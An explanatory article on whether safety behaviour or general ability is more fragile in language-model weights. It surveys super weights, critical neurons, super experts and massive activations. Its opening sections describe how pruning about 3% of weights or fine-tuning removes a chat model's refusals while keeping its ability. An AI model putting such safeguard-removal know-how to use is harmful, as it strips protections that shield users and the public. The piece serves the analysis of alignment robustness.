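# Are capabilities or safety behavior more fragile in a language model's weights?

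## What does it mean for a behavior to be fragile in a model's weights?

A language model is a program that continues text by doing arithmetic on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training determines the weights, which then stay the same for every user and question. Everything the model does, from spelling a word to declining to help with fraud, depends on these weights. A behavior is fragile when a small change to the weights is enough to make it disappear.

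Two experiments seem to conflict on which behaviors are fragile. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, deleted about 3% of a chat model's weights, and the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests while keeping most of its accuracy on ordinary tasks. Researchers at Apple deleted one weight, a "super weight", from an older model of the same family, and that model could no longer write meaningful text. These results could mean that safety is fragile and capability is robust, which would fit the wider claim that alignment lags behind capability. Or both may depend on few weights, and the results may differ because the researchers were looking for different things.

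### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and as many as tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, with a dozen layers in small models and more than a hundred in some large ones (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

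Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between tokens by reading from one token's vector and writing to another's. The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. Each part adds its result to the vector rather than replacing it, so at any point in the stack the vector is the original token's vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They also point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A fault in an early layer can therefore reach every later layer.

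The feed-forward layer matters most for what follows. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gives it as two matrices with a simple function between them:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the token's vector. The matrix K, the up-projection, spreads x over a larger number of hidden units. The function f, in its simplest version, turns negative values into zero. The matrix V, the down-projection, brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. (Many current models put a third, gating matrix beside the up-projection; the down-projection does the same job in both designs.)

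A neuron is one of those hidden units. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes it as one vector of incoming weights and one of outgoing weights. The better x matches the incoming vector, the more of the outgoing vector the layer adds to the stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, a layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. A stream 4,096 numbers wide would therefore have 16,384 neurons per layer and a down-projection of about 67 million weights. Deleting one neuron would mean deleting its 8,192 incoming and outgoing weights. Wei and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single entry of a matrix, so the "neurons" they deleted were individual weights.

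Wei and colleagues also removed "ranks", their name for the components you get by writing a matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row. You can write any matrix this way, and a square matrix 4,096 wide needs at most 4,096 components. Removing one generally shifts weights all over the matrix a little, in a coordinated way, without setting any of them to zero.

An activation is a number the model computes while it processes a text, such as how strongly a neuron responds to the current token. Activations change with the input, while the weights, which are stored in the model's file, stay the same. Ablation means deleting part of a model, usually by setting it to zero, to see what depends on it.

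### Pretraining, safety training and refusal

Pretraining gives a model nearly all of its ability. The model predicts each next token across trillions of tokens of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the correct token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on examples of instructions paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Usually they also apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several responses and a second model learns to predict the rankings. The language model's weights are then adjusted to favor responses that the second model scores highly. Safety training is the part of this later training that deals with harmful requests, which the model should typically decline.

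According to Barolo, supervised fine-tuning updates all the parameters, so no part of the model is reserved for safety. If refusals do turn out to depend on a few weights, that is a result of training, not something developers designed. Barolo also notes that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, learned from roughly 13,000 written demonstrations, a tiny amount compared with the text used in pretraining. (Modern systems often use millions.) Learning a behavior so late and from so little data is a reason to suspect that it is shallow, but the amount of data doesn't determine how many weights the behavior needs.

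Refusal became the usual stand-in for safety partly because it is easy to count. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) gives the common definition of refusal as intentional noncompliance with a request because of safety constraints, policy violations or an unsuitable context. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits a refusal into a short, formulaic statement and a rationale, and a program can find the formulaic part by searching for a few phrases. Counting refusals also suited the way models were trained. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright.

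Refusal rate is still a narrow measure of safety. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) notes that models often refuse harmless requests that merely resemble harmful ones, and counting refusals alone makes such models look safe. A refusal also doesn't show that the model has identified the harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that process video and sound as well as text, and checked separately whether they recognized what was harmful about each request. The models refused 50.2% of the requests whose harm they recognized and 24.4% of the others, so recognition made refusal more likely but wasn't required for it or enough to ensure it.

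Refusing is sometimes the wrong response. Child-safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) consistently judged refusals to young people in difficulty to be harmful and a missed chance to support them. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to training based on whether the answer is safe. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display, which could be a question about a holiday show or about explosives. Counting refusals also doesn't measure honesty. Most weight-deletion experiments still measure refusal, so "safety" in their results means refusal of harmful requests unless they specify something wider.

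### Perplexity, accuracy and attack success

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. One takes the probability the model gave to each token that really came next, averages the logarithms, and reverses the sign and the logarithm:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower is better.

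Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test questions a model gets right with no worked examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues average it over six standard tests of reading, inference and everyday or scientific knowledge, and their intact 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.58. Three of the tests offer two answers per question and three offer four, so blind guessing would average about 0.38. Wei and colleagues still count 0.50 as reasonable ability, but a fall from 0.58 to 0.50 covers about two fifths of the distance to guessing. Software for such tests usually compares only the probabilities a model assigns to the candidate answers, so the model never has to write a sentence.

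Attack success rate measures how unsafe a model is. It is the share of harmful requests for which a judge labels the response a success for the attack. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. The name comes from jailbreaking, where the attack is an altered prompt; in a weight experiment, the model is altered instead, and the request can be plain. Wei and colleagues used a list of phrases and counted a response as a success if it contained none of the usual signs of refusal. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but it can count a compliant answer as a refusal because it contains a refusal phrase, and it can miss a refusal in unusual words. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) acknowledges both problems with its own list of 30 phrases. The choice of judge also changes the result a great deal. In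 *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found an average success rate of 68% using refusal phrases and 27% using a judge model that also assessed how specific and convincing the answer was.

For damaged models there is a worse problem: gibberish contains no refusal phrases. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula that shows how far this can mislead. If α is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless responses it wrongly counts as harmful, then on average

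measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose a deletion leaves a model that answers 10% of harmful requests and produces nonsense for half of the others. If the judge is a phrase list that counts both the answers and the nonsense as answers, the measured rate would be 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90, or 55%. The judge's error rate has changed along with the model, so using the same judge before and after the deletion doesn't make the two rates comparable.

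The number of attempts matters too. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A success rate based on the best of many responses therefore measures something different from one based on a single response.

### Four ways to disturb the weights

Every experiment of this kind replaces the trained weights W with W + Δ and tests the model again. The experiments differ in how many weights Δ changes, how large Δ is, and whether someone chose it to affect a particular behavior.

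Deleting chosen weights means setting them to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. The damage depends mostly on which weights are chosen. Apple reports that removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, did only marginal damage. But when Wei and colleagues deleted 10% of the weights at random as a baseline, accuracy fell below 0.5 and safety also declined noticeably. So it makes little sense to call a behavior fragile without specifying which change to the weights disrupts it.

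Random noise adds a small random number to every weight. Because the noise isn't targeted, it tests how far the weights can move from their trained values in a typical direction before a behavior is lost. A behavior could survive a lot of noise and still disappear when someone deletes a few specific weights, because random changes almost never alter those weights much.

Compressing a whole model usually means quantizing it, which stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of the 32 or 16 used in training. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value available at the lower precision. Like noise, this changes almost every weight slightly, but the errors depend on the weights themselves, and people routinely quantize real models to save memory.

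Further training, or fine-tuning, changes many weights by small amounts that together improve the model on new examples. Low-rank adaptation, a common and more efficient version, trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning can damage refusals even when the new examples are harmless, as Wei and colleagues confirmed on their own model. A random change of the same size does not necessarily have this effect, because fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction.

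### Matched perturbations

A matched perturbation is the same kind and size of change to the weights, with comparable tests for safety and ability. The kind of change includes how the weights were chosen. If deleting weights found by a long search for those behind refusal is compared with deleting random weights, the difference mostly reflects the search. Size can mean the number of weights changed or the total length of Δ, and the two measures can give very different results. Noise changes every weight, but its Δ may still be shorter than the Δ from deleting a few large weights.

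Chouldechova and colleagues also call for comparable tests when comparing attack success rates in general. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would not show which drug is better, however large the trial. Their analysis covers attacks through prompts, not tampering with weights, but the same requirement applies.

An invented example shows what goes wrong without a match. Each row after the first shows the same model with the same number of weights deleted.

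| Weights deleted | Harmful requests refused | Arithmetic problems solved | Average accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 60% | 70% |
| Chosen to stop refusals and spare the rest | 10% | 58% | 68% |
| Chosen at random | 95% | 59% | 69% |
| Chosen to stop arithmetic and spare the rest | 96% | 6% | 68% |

In the first two rows, safety falls and accuracy does not, but that alone doesn't show that safety is the fragile part. The random deletion rules out one explanation, that refusals break whenever anything is missing. It doesn't rule out that any single behavior could be removed without harming the others if someone searched for its weights. The last row tests that possibility for arithmetic. In this invented model, arithmetic turns out to be as separable as refusal, meaning that one can remove either and leave the other behaviors intact, so safety is not special in this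 respect.

The first two rows were misleading because they compared one narrow behavior with an average over many. An average can hide a large loss on one task. If arithmetic were one of six equally weighted tasks, losing 54 points on it would lower the average by only 9. Deleting a super weight creates the opposite problem. It damages the model so broadly that there are no coherent refusals left to count, and scoring the output with a phrase list could make this look like a total loss of safety. If the last row of the table had shown arithmetic at 55% after an equally thorough search, the experiment would have been real evidence that refusal is easier to remove than arithmetic.

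## Can deleting one weight destroy a model's general ability?

Deleting one weight can destroy the general ability of some models. The clearest case is Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023 with about 7 billion weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of those weights to zero, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Given a sentence about a favorite condiment to continue, the intact model wrote "mustard", while the damaged one produced punctuation and stray characters.

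Llama-7B's average accuracy on seven standard tests also fell, from 70.1% before the deletion to 35.1% after it. The lower score is still slightly above chance, although the paper describes it as guessing. Blind guessing would average about 29%, given the number of options in each test, and the damaged model still scored 39% on SciQ, a science quiz with four options. On LAMBADA, the only one of the seven tests in which the model has to supply a word itself, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. So a model can lose the ability to write and still rank ready-made answers a little better than chance, which matters for several of the results below.

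The size of the weight doesn't explain this. In the control experiment mentioned earlier, Yu and colleagues kept the super weight and deleted the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight. Average accuracy fell by less than one point, to 69.2%, and perplexity rose only to 6.08. This did far less harm than deleting the super weight, even though it changed the model more, measured by either the number of weights deleted or the length of Δ.

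### How one forward pass finds a super weight

A forward pass is a single run of the model over a text. Finding a super weight takes one forward pass and no test data, because super weights leave a trace in the activations. The search looks at the down-projection, the last matrix of each feed-forward layer. For one token, each number in its output is a sum:

y_j = Σ_k W_jk · h_k

Here h_k is the value of hidden unit k, and W_jk is the weight that connects it to y_j, coordinate j of the output. The sum normally consists of thousands of small terms. If one hidden unit has an extreme value and its weight is also unusually large, their product dominates the sum, and y_j ≈ W_jk · h_k.

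As an invented example, suppose one hidden unit has a value of 400 and a weight of 2, while the other 11,000 or so have values around 0.1 and weights around 0.02. The first unit contributes 800 to the sum. The others would contribute about 22 in total, even if all their terms had the same sign.

Yu and colleagues therefore record the largest input and the largest output of the down-projection in every layer. When both spike in the same layer, the input spike identifies a hidden unit and the output spike identifies a coordinate, and the one weight connecting them becomes a candidate. They remove that weight and repeat the search until the extreme activations have mostly gone. Deleting a candidate weight is still necessary to show that the model depends on it.

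### What the weight does for the model

Yu and colleagues call the output spike a super activation. It enters the residual stream and persists through the later layers, at the same position and with the same magnitude whatever the prompt. Earlier researchers had described such values as massive activations but had not traced them to individual weights. Deleting the super weight in Llama-7B shrank the super activation by 75%.

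Deleting the weight may cause the collapse only because it removes this one activation. To test this, Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the super activation in the layer where it normally first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to about 50%, recovering roughly 42% of the lost accuracy. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell only to 721, so the model was still badly broken.

Even the 42% may be too high. The restored model's scores on two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande, match the intact model's to the second decimal place, while its scores on the other five remain far below. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error. On the other five tests alone, the model regained about 31% of what it had lost. Whichever figure is right, much of the damage has another cause, possibly that the super weight acts on every token and not only on the one that carries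 the extreme value.

Deleting the weight also shifts the model's predictions toward stopwords, the common words and punctuation marks that carry little meaning. In Llama-7B, the average probability over 500 prompts about doubled for "the", rose about fivefold for a period and rose about tenfold for a comma. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the deletion, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%.

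Deleting the super weight destroys the model's general ability, but making it larger does not, so the weight doesn't have to keep its exact trained value. Yu and colleagues multiplied it by various factors, and a well-chosen one raised Llama-7B's average accuracy by about 0.4 points.

The paper lists super weights for nine models from 2023 and 2024: five from Meta's Llama and Llama 2 series, two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, Mistral-7B, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Four models have a single super weight, and the others have between two and six. All of them are in down-projections. One of the four in OLMo-7B is about three quarters of the way through the model, although super weights are supposed to be in early layers.

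Later training doesn't seem to move the super weights, which are in the same places in the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B as in the base models. Wei and colleagues deleted refusals from the chat version of Llama-2-7B, so a single model appears to have weak points for both general ability and refusal.

### Ten models, two ways of choosing weights

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) of Amazon Web Services repeated the deletion in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They zeroed the weights at the positions the Apple team had published for five models, and the two largest weights they could find in the down-projections of five others. ARC-Easy, in the table below, is a set of school science questions, mostly with four options. Winogrande is a test of choosing which of two words fits a sentence.

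| Model | How they chose the weights | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Published positions | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 61.6% → 49.3% |
| OLMo-7B | Published positions | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 67.5% → 62.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | Published positions | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 73.5% → 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Published position | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% | 75.3% → 49.5% |
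| Llama-3-8B | Published positions | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% | 73.9% → 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Size alone | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% | 73.3% → 73.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Size alone | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% | 69.4% → 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Size alone | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% | 60.9% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Size alone | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% | 62.7% → 63.0% |
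| Gemma-2-9B-it | Size alone | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% | 75.9% → 76.0% |

Deleting the weights at the published positions made perplexity rise enormously in all five models, and accuracy fell to chance or close to it in four of them. Only the Mistral-7B result tests the claim about a single weight, because the other four models lost between two and six weights at once. It is also unclear where the Llama-3-8B positions came from, since Apple's directory of super weights includes no Llama 3 model.

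OLMo-7B is unusual because it still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly even though its perplexity rose about 4,400-fold. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this partly to the multiple-choice format and partly to a larger model's spare capacity, but Mistral-7B is about the same size and fell to 25.6% on the same test. They zeroed only two of the four super weights listed for OLMo-7B, which could be a simpler explanation. They didn't report a test with all four zeroed.

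The five models in the lower half of the table lost nothing measurable. Subramanian and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the damage "does not universally apply to all LLMs". Their experiment can't support that conclusion, because they looked for super weights by ranking weights by size, which would have missed the original one. In Llama-7B the super weight isn't the largest weight, and deleting 7,000 of the largest other weights did almost nothing. A weight's effect depends on its product with the activation it multiplies, and a ranking by size leaves out the activation. Zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B was harmless, even though they are larger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83).

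In their appendix, the same researchers make the narrower claim that high magnitude isn't enough to identify a super weight, and their results support it. To show that one of the five models lacks super weights, someone would have to search it for activation spikes and then delete the candidates.

Searching for spikes with a single prompt could also mislead if the spikes depended on the prompt. Subramanian and colleagues checked this in OLMo-1B with 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in every passage. The spikes are therefore stable, but Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for that model, so it is unclear how many of the nine positions the model needs.

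In separate experiments, Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 supposed super weights while freezing the rest of the model, and both OLMo models fell to chance accuracy on ARC-Easy. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%. The paper is inconsistent about whether it picked the supposed super weights by size or by spikes, so the result may apply to very large weights in general.

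### Critical neurons in 21 models

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, tested a wider range of models with a different kind of deletion. They set activations to zero while the model was running and left the stored weights unchanged. They call the units they silenced "neurons", but the word seems to cover every output of the model's components, because they count over 1.1 billion neurons in a model with 72 billion weights, far more than its feed-forward layers have hidden units. Most of the critical ones were in down-projections, where silencing one output has the same effect as deleting all the thousands of weights that feed it, a much larger intervention than deleting one weight.

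Their search adds random noise to the input many times and ranks the neurons by how strongly each one reacts. It then turns them off one by one in that order until the model's perplexity on a short passage is at least ten times its original value. In the 21 models tested, which had 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, this took 3 to 45 neurons. Three were enough for both Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.2 to about 22,400, and Google's Gemma-7B, whose perplexity reached 6 × 10²¹.

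Qin and colleagues got almost the same perplexities when they repeated the test on three smaller models at higher numerical precision, which suggests that the large values reflect a real failure rather than an arithmetic overflow. They also tested three models of 70 or 72 billion weights on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions, and all three scored zero on all seven. These tests required the models to write their answers, which helps explain why the scores fell below guessing. The models scored zero even where the scoring was lenient. The coding benchmark, for instance, only checked whether the output contained recognizable code.

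As with super weights, the result depends on how the neurons are chosen. In the same three large models, Qin and colleagues also silenced up to 1,000 neurons chosen at random, by largest activation, or by largest gradient (how much a small change in the neuron would affect the error). None of these methods caused a comparable collapse.

Three of the models in which the search by size found nothing, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, also appear in this study (the Llama models in their instruction-tuned versions). All three collapsed after losing 4, 4 and 11 neurons, respectively. So these models do depend on a very small number of neurons, which the ranking by size missed.

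They may still lack a super weight in the strict sense. For the two Llama models, Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical neurons. Silencing any one of them raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B from 17.9 to at most 18.5. Silencing three raised it to at most 24.9, and silencing all four raised it to almost 1.6 million. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern. If removing a whole neuron does so little, removing one of its weights is unlikely to do much more. These results suggest that the neurons can compensate for one another and that the model fails only when all four are silenced, though there could still be a super weight elsewhere in the model.

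### Super experts

All the models discussed so far are dense, meaning that every layer uses all its weights on every token. Many of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. This design might spread the model's abilities over more weights.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a few experts still matter far more than the rest. They looked for "super experts", whose down-projections produce extreme outputs and contribute to the massive activations, and found 3 of 6,144 in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, 10 of 15,677 in DeepSeek-R1 and 1 of 256 in Mistral's Mixtral. As with super weights, the base and chat versions of a model have the same super experts.

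Removing the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its average score on nine tests from 70.2 to 55.0. The loss was largest in grade-school mathematics, where the score fell from 89.6 to 42.4. Mixtral and the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite each lost about 27% of their average score. These losses are serious, but all three models kept well over half of their average scores. When Su and colleagues removed randomly chosen experts instead, the average changed by less than 0.3% in all three models.

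DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did much worse without its ten super experts. Its average score on five difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming fell from 75.6 to 1.8, although its perplexity only rose from 3.33 to 5.18. This is probably because perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token given the correct preceding text, whereas in a long solution the model has to build on its own earlier output, where small errors can add up. OLMo-7B showed the opposite mismatch, with enormous perplexity but mostly correct answers. Neither perplexity nor accuracy alone is enough to tell whether a model has lost its general ability.

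An expert contains millions of weights, so a super expert is a much coarser unit than a super weight. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on Ceramic.ai's company blog, looked for super weights inside the experts. Every mixture-of-experts model he tested had activation spikes, but zeroing the candidate weights destroyed coherent writing only in Qwen3. The three weights he found there were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. By his figures, those experts hold roughly 14 million weights, about 0.046% of the model's total.

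This finding is preliminary. It comes from a company blog and relies on a benchmark of only 570 questions. Some spikes that appeared with one prompt vanished when Wesel averaged over 100 others, so some of his candidates may have been false. In some models, spikes remained after he removed every candidate, and he suspected that they came from outside the down-projection. He got his samples of nonsense from the damaged Qwen3 by choosing tokens more randomly than usual. With ordinary settings, the model often ended its reply at once. Wesel suggests, but hasn't tested, that most mixtures of experts lack super weights because their training penalizes uneven use of the experts, and that Qwen3's training applies this penalty more loosely.

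### How far the finding extends

Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model, provides stronger evidence that some models are less exposed. Qin and colleagues had to silence more critical neurons in it than in any of the other 20 models they tested. Silencing 45 raised its perplexity from 7.4 to 101, and silencing even 1,000 didn't raise it a hundredfold. The model was still badly damaged, but far less than the others, which collapsed. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the 14-billion-parameter model in the same series needed only four neurons silenced and the 72-billion-parameter one only three. The search follows a single ranking of neurons, so a better ranking might find a smaller set.

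The evidence for Llama-3.1-8B is less clear. It is one of the five models in which Subramanian and colleagues found no super weight, and the critical-neuron study didn't include it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on a larger unit, an attention head, which is one of several parts of an attention layer that work in parallel. Removing a single head from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its average score over 13 tests from 70.3 to 29.1, and its score in grade-school mathematics from 78.5 to 1.2. A head in this model has about a million weights, so the test can't show whether the model has a super weight. But it shows that ability is concentrated in this model too, and that the critical part can be outside the feed-forward layers.

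The evidence that deleting one weight can completely destroy a model's general ability comes from dense models released in 2023, mainly Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. In the 2024 dense models tested at the level of weights, researchers zeroed between two and six at once, and nobody has reported whether one would have been enough. For Gemma and most of the Qwen2.5 series, also from 2024, the evidence is about neurons rather than individual weights. In mixture-of-experts models released between 2023 and 2025, the smallest unit tested in scholarly work is an expert, and the damage ranges from a loss of about a fifth of the average score to nearly all of it.

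Extreme activations have been found in more models than have been proven to depend on a single weight. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, describes tokens with extremely large vectors in "almost all contemporary LLMs". How training produces these vectors and whether a model could work without them are separate questions.

All the models in these deletion tests have publicly available weights, and the newest date from 2025. Outsiders can't run the same tests on the leading commercial models because their developers keep the weights private. None of the experiments counted refusals, so they measure how easily deletion breaks general ability but not how it affects safety behavior.

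## Why do models depend on a few extreme values, and must they?

Deleting a super weight damages a model partly by shrinking one enormous activation, and most language models have a few activations like this. Whether the model's collapse is a loss of skill depends on what these activations do. In the models researchers have tested, they act as constants that the rest of the network relies on. Models trained in other ways can be equally capable without them.

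### Outlier features and massive activations

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found outlier features while trying to run models in 8-bit arithmetic. Rounding to 8 bits puts 127 steps between zero and the largest magnitude in a group of numbers. A single value of 60 therefore makes each step about 0.47, and an ordinary value of 0.2 rounds to zero. Simple versions of this rounding began to fail in models with roughly 6.7 billion weights, and they traced the failure to a few coordinates of the residual stream. They count a coordinate as an outlier feature if its magnitude reaches 6 in at least 25% of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. When a 6.7-billion-weight model processed 2,048 tokens, about 150,000 activations had a magnitude of at least 6, all of them in six coordinates.

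Zeroing the outlier features (at most seven) raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by 0.1%. This shows that the outlier features matter but doesn't explain what they do.

A massive activation is a single number, at one coordinate of one token's vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to activations with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. When Llama-2-7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations at a middle layer qualify. They are always on the first token and on the first period or line break.

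Sun and colleagues also searched Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B for outlier features, as *LLM.int8()* defines them. They found 10 and 25, respectively, and none shared a coordinate with a massive activation. The definitions partly explain this, since an outlier feature must be large on at least 6% of tokens, which rules out a value that is large on only one or two tokens of a long text. But a coordinate could meet both definitions by being fairly large on many tokens and enormous on one, and neither model had such a coordinate. So a model has at least two sets of extreme values, and an experiment on one doesn't establish what the other is for.

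### How a massive activation becomes a constant

In many models the extreme value appears in a single layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces it through Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Before one particular layer, the first token's vector is about as large as any other. The feed-forward part of that layer, helped by the normalization step just before it, then makes the vector hundreds of times larger. The residual stream carries the extreme value through later layers almost unchanged. This is consistent with the position of the super weights, which are mostly in early down-projections.

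Shi and colleagues report the same sudden jump across model families, but it may not be universal. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a jump followed by a plateau in some families and a gradual rise through the layers in others, including Google's Gemma.

What happens next depends on normalization. Before computing attention, a layer divides every coordinate of a token's vector by the vector's root mean square (and then applies learned scaling factors):

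x_i / √( (1/d) · Σ x_j² )

Here d is the width of the vector, which is 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. The two largest massive activations in that model average about 2,557 and −1,507, while a typical activation is about 0.2. Those two values alone make the divisor about 46. After the division they are about 55 and −32, and a typical coordinate is about 0.004, so almost nothing is left of the word the token stood for.

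Attention then computes a query, a key and a value from each normalized vector. It scores one token against another by multiplying the first one's query by the second one's key. The softmax function turns each token's scores into shares that add up to 1, and the token receives a mixture of values in those proportions. The normalized vector of the text's first token is nearly the same for every text, so its key and value are too.

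Sun and colleagues found that most attention scores between ordinary tokens are negative, while the token with the massive activations gets slightly positive scores. Softmax magnifies the difference. If 20 ordinary tokens each scored −4 and the first token scored 1, for example, the first token would get 88% of the attention. Researchers call a token like this an attention sink.

The output for any token k then has two parts:

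output_k = Σ (sink tokens) p_i · v_i + Σ (other tokens) p_i · v_i

where p_i is the share of attention that goes to token i, and v_i is that token's value. The first sum is almost identical for every token and every text. In effect the layer adds a constant vector, which engineers call a bias, although nobody put a bias there when designing the model.

Training may produce this arrangement because a head's attention shares have to add up to 1. A head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to distribute its attention, and a token with a fixed, uninformative value is a harmless place to put it. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it.

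### Replacing the value by its average

Zeroing a massive activation removes both its usual size and any information it carries about the particular text. To separate these effects, Sun and colleagues ran a second intervention, replacing each massive activation with its average over 100 other texts. The average has the usual size but carries no information about the text being processed. They made the replacement only in the layer where the massive activations first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally.

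Setting the massive activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729 in Llama-2-13B and from 5.47 to infinity in Llama-2-7B. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 71.9% to 37.5% in the 13B model and from 69.0% to 36.8% in the 7B model, no better than blind guessing, which would average about 40%. Replacing the massive activations with their averages left perplexity at 4.88 and 5.47 and changed accuracy by at most 0.02 points. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations also did no harm.

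The values therefore hold no information the model needs about the text. Zeroing them ruins the model because training adjusted the later layers with those values present. Without them, the first token gets an ordinary key, attention spreads to words the heads would otherwise ignore, and the constant vector disappears from one layer after another.

Four numbers can't hold grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge, yet putting them back restores everything. The skills must have stayed intact in the other weights, though the model couldn't use them. This is a better argument than pointing out that the four values are constant, since every weight is constant and that alone doesn't show they hold no skill. The collapse therefore shows that the network can't run without a particular setting, but it doesn't show that the network stores its skills in a fragile way.

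Some models don't need the setting. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated both interventions on a wider range of models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for 14 of them.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
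| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

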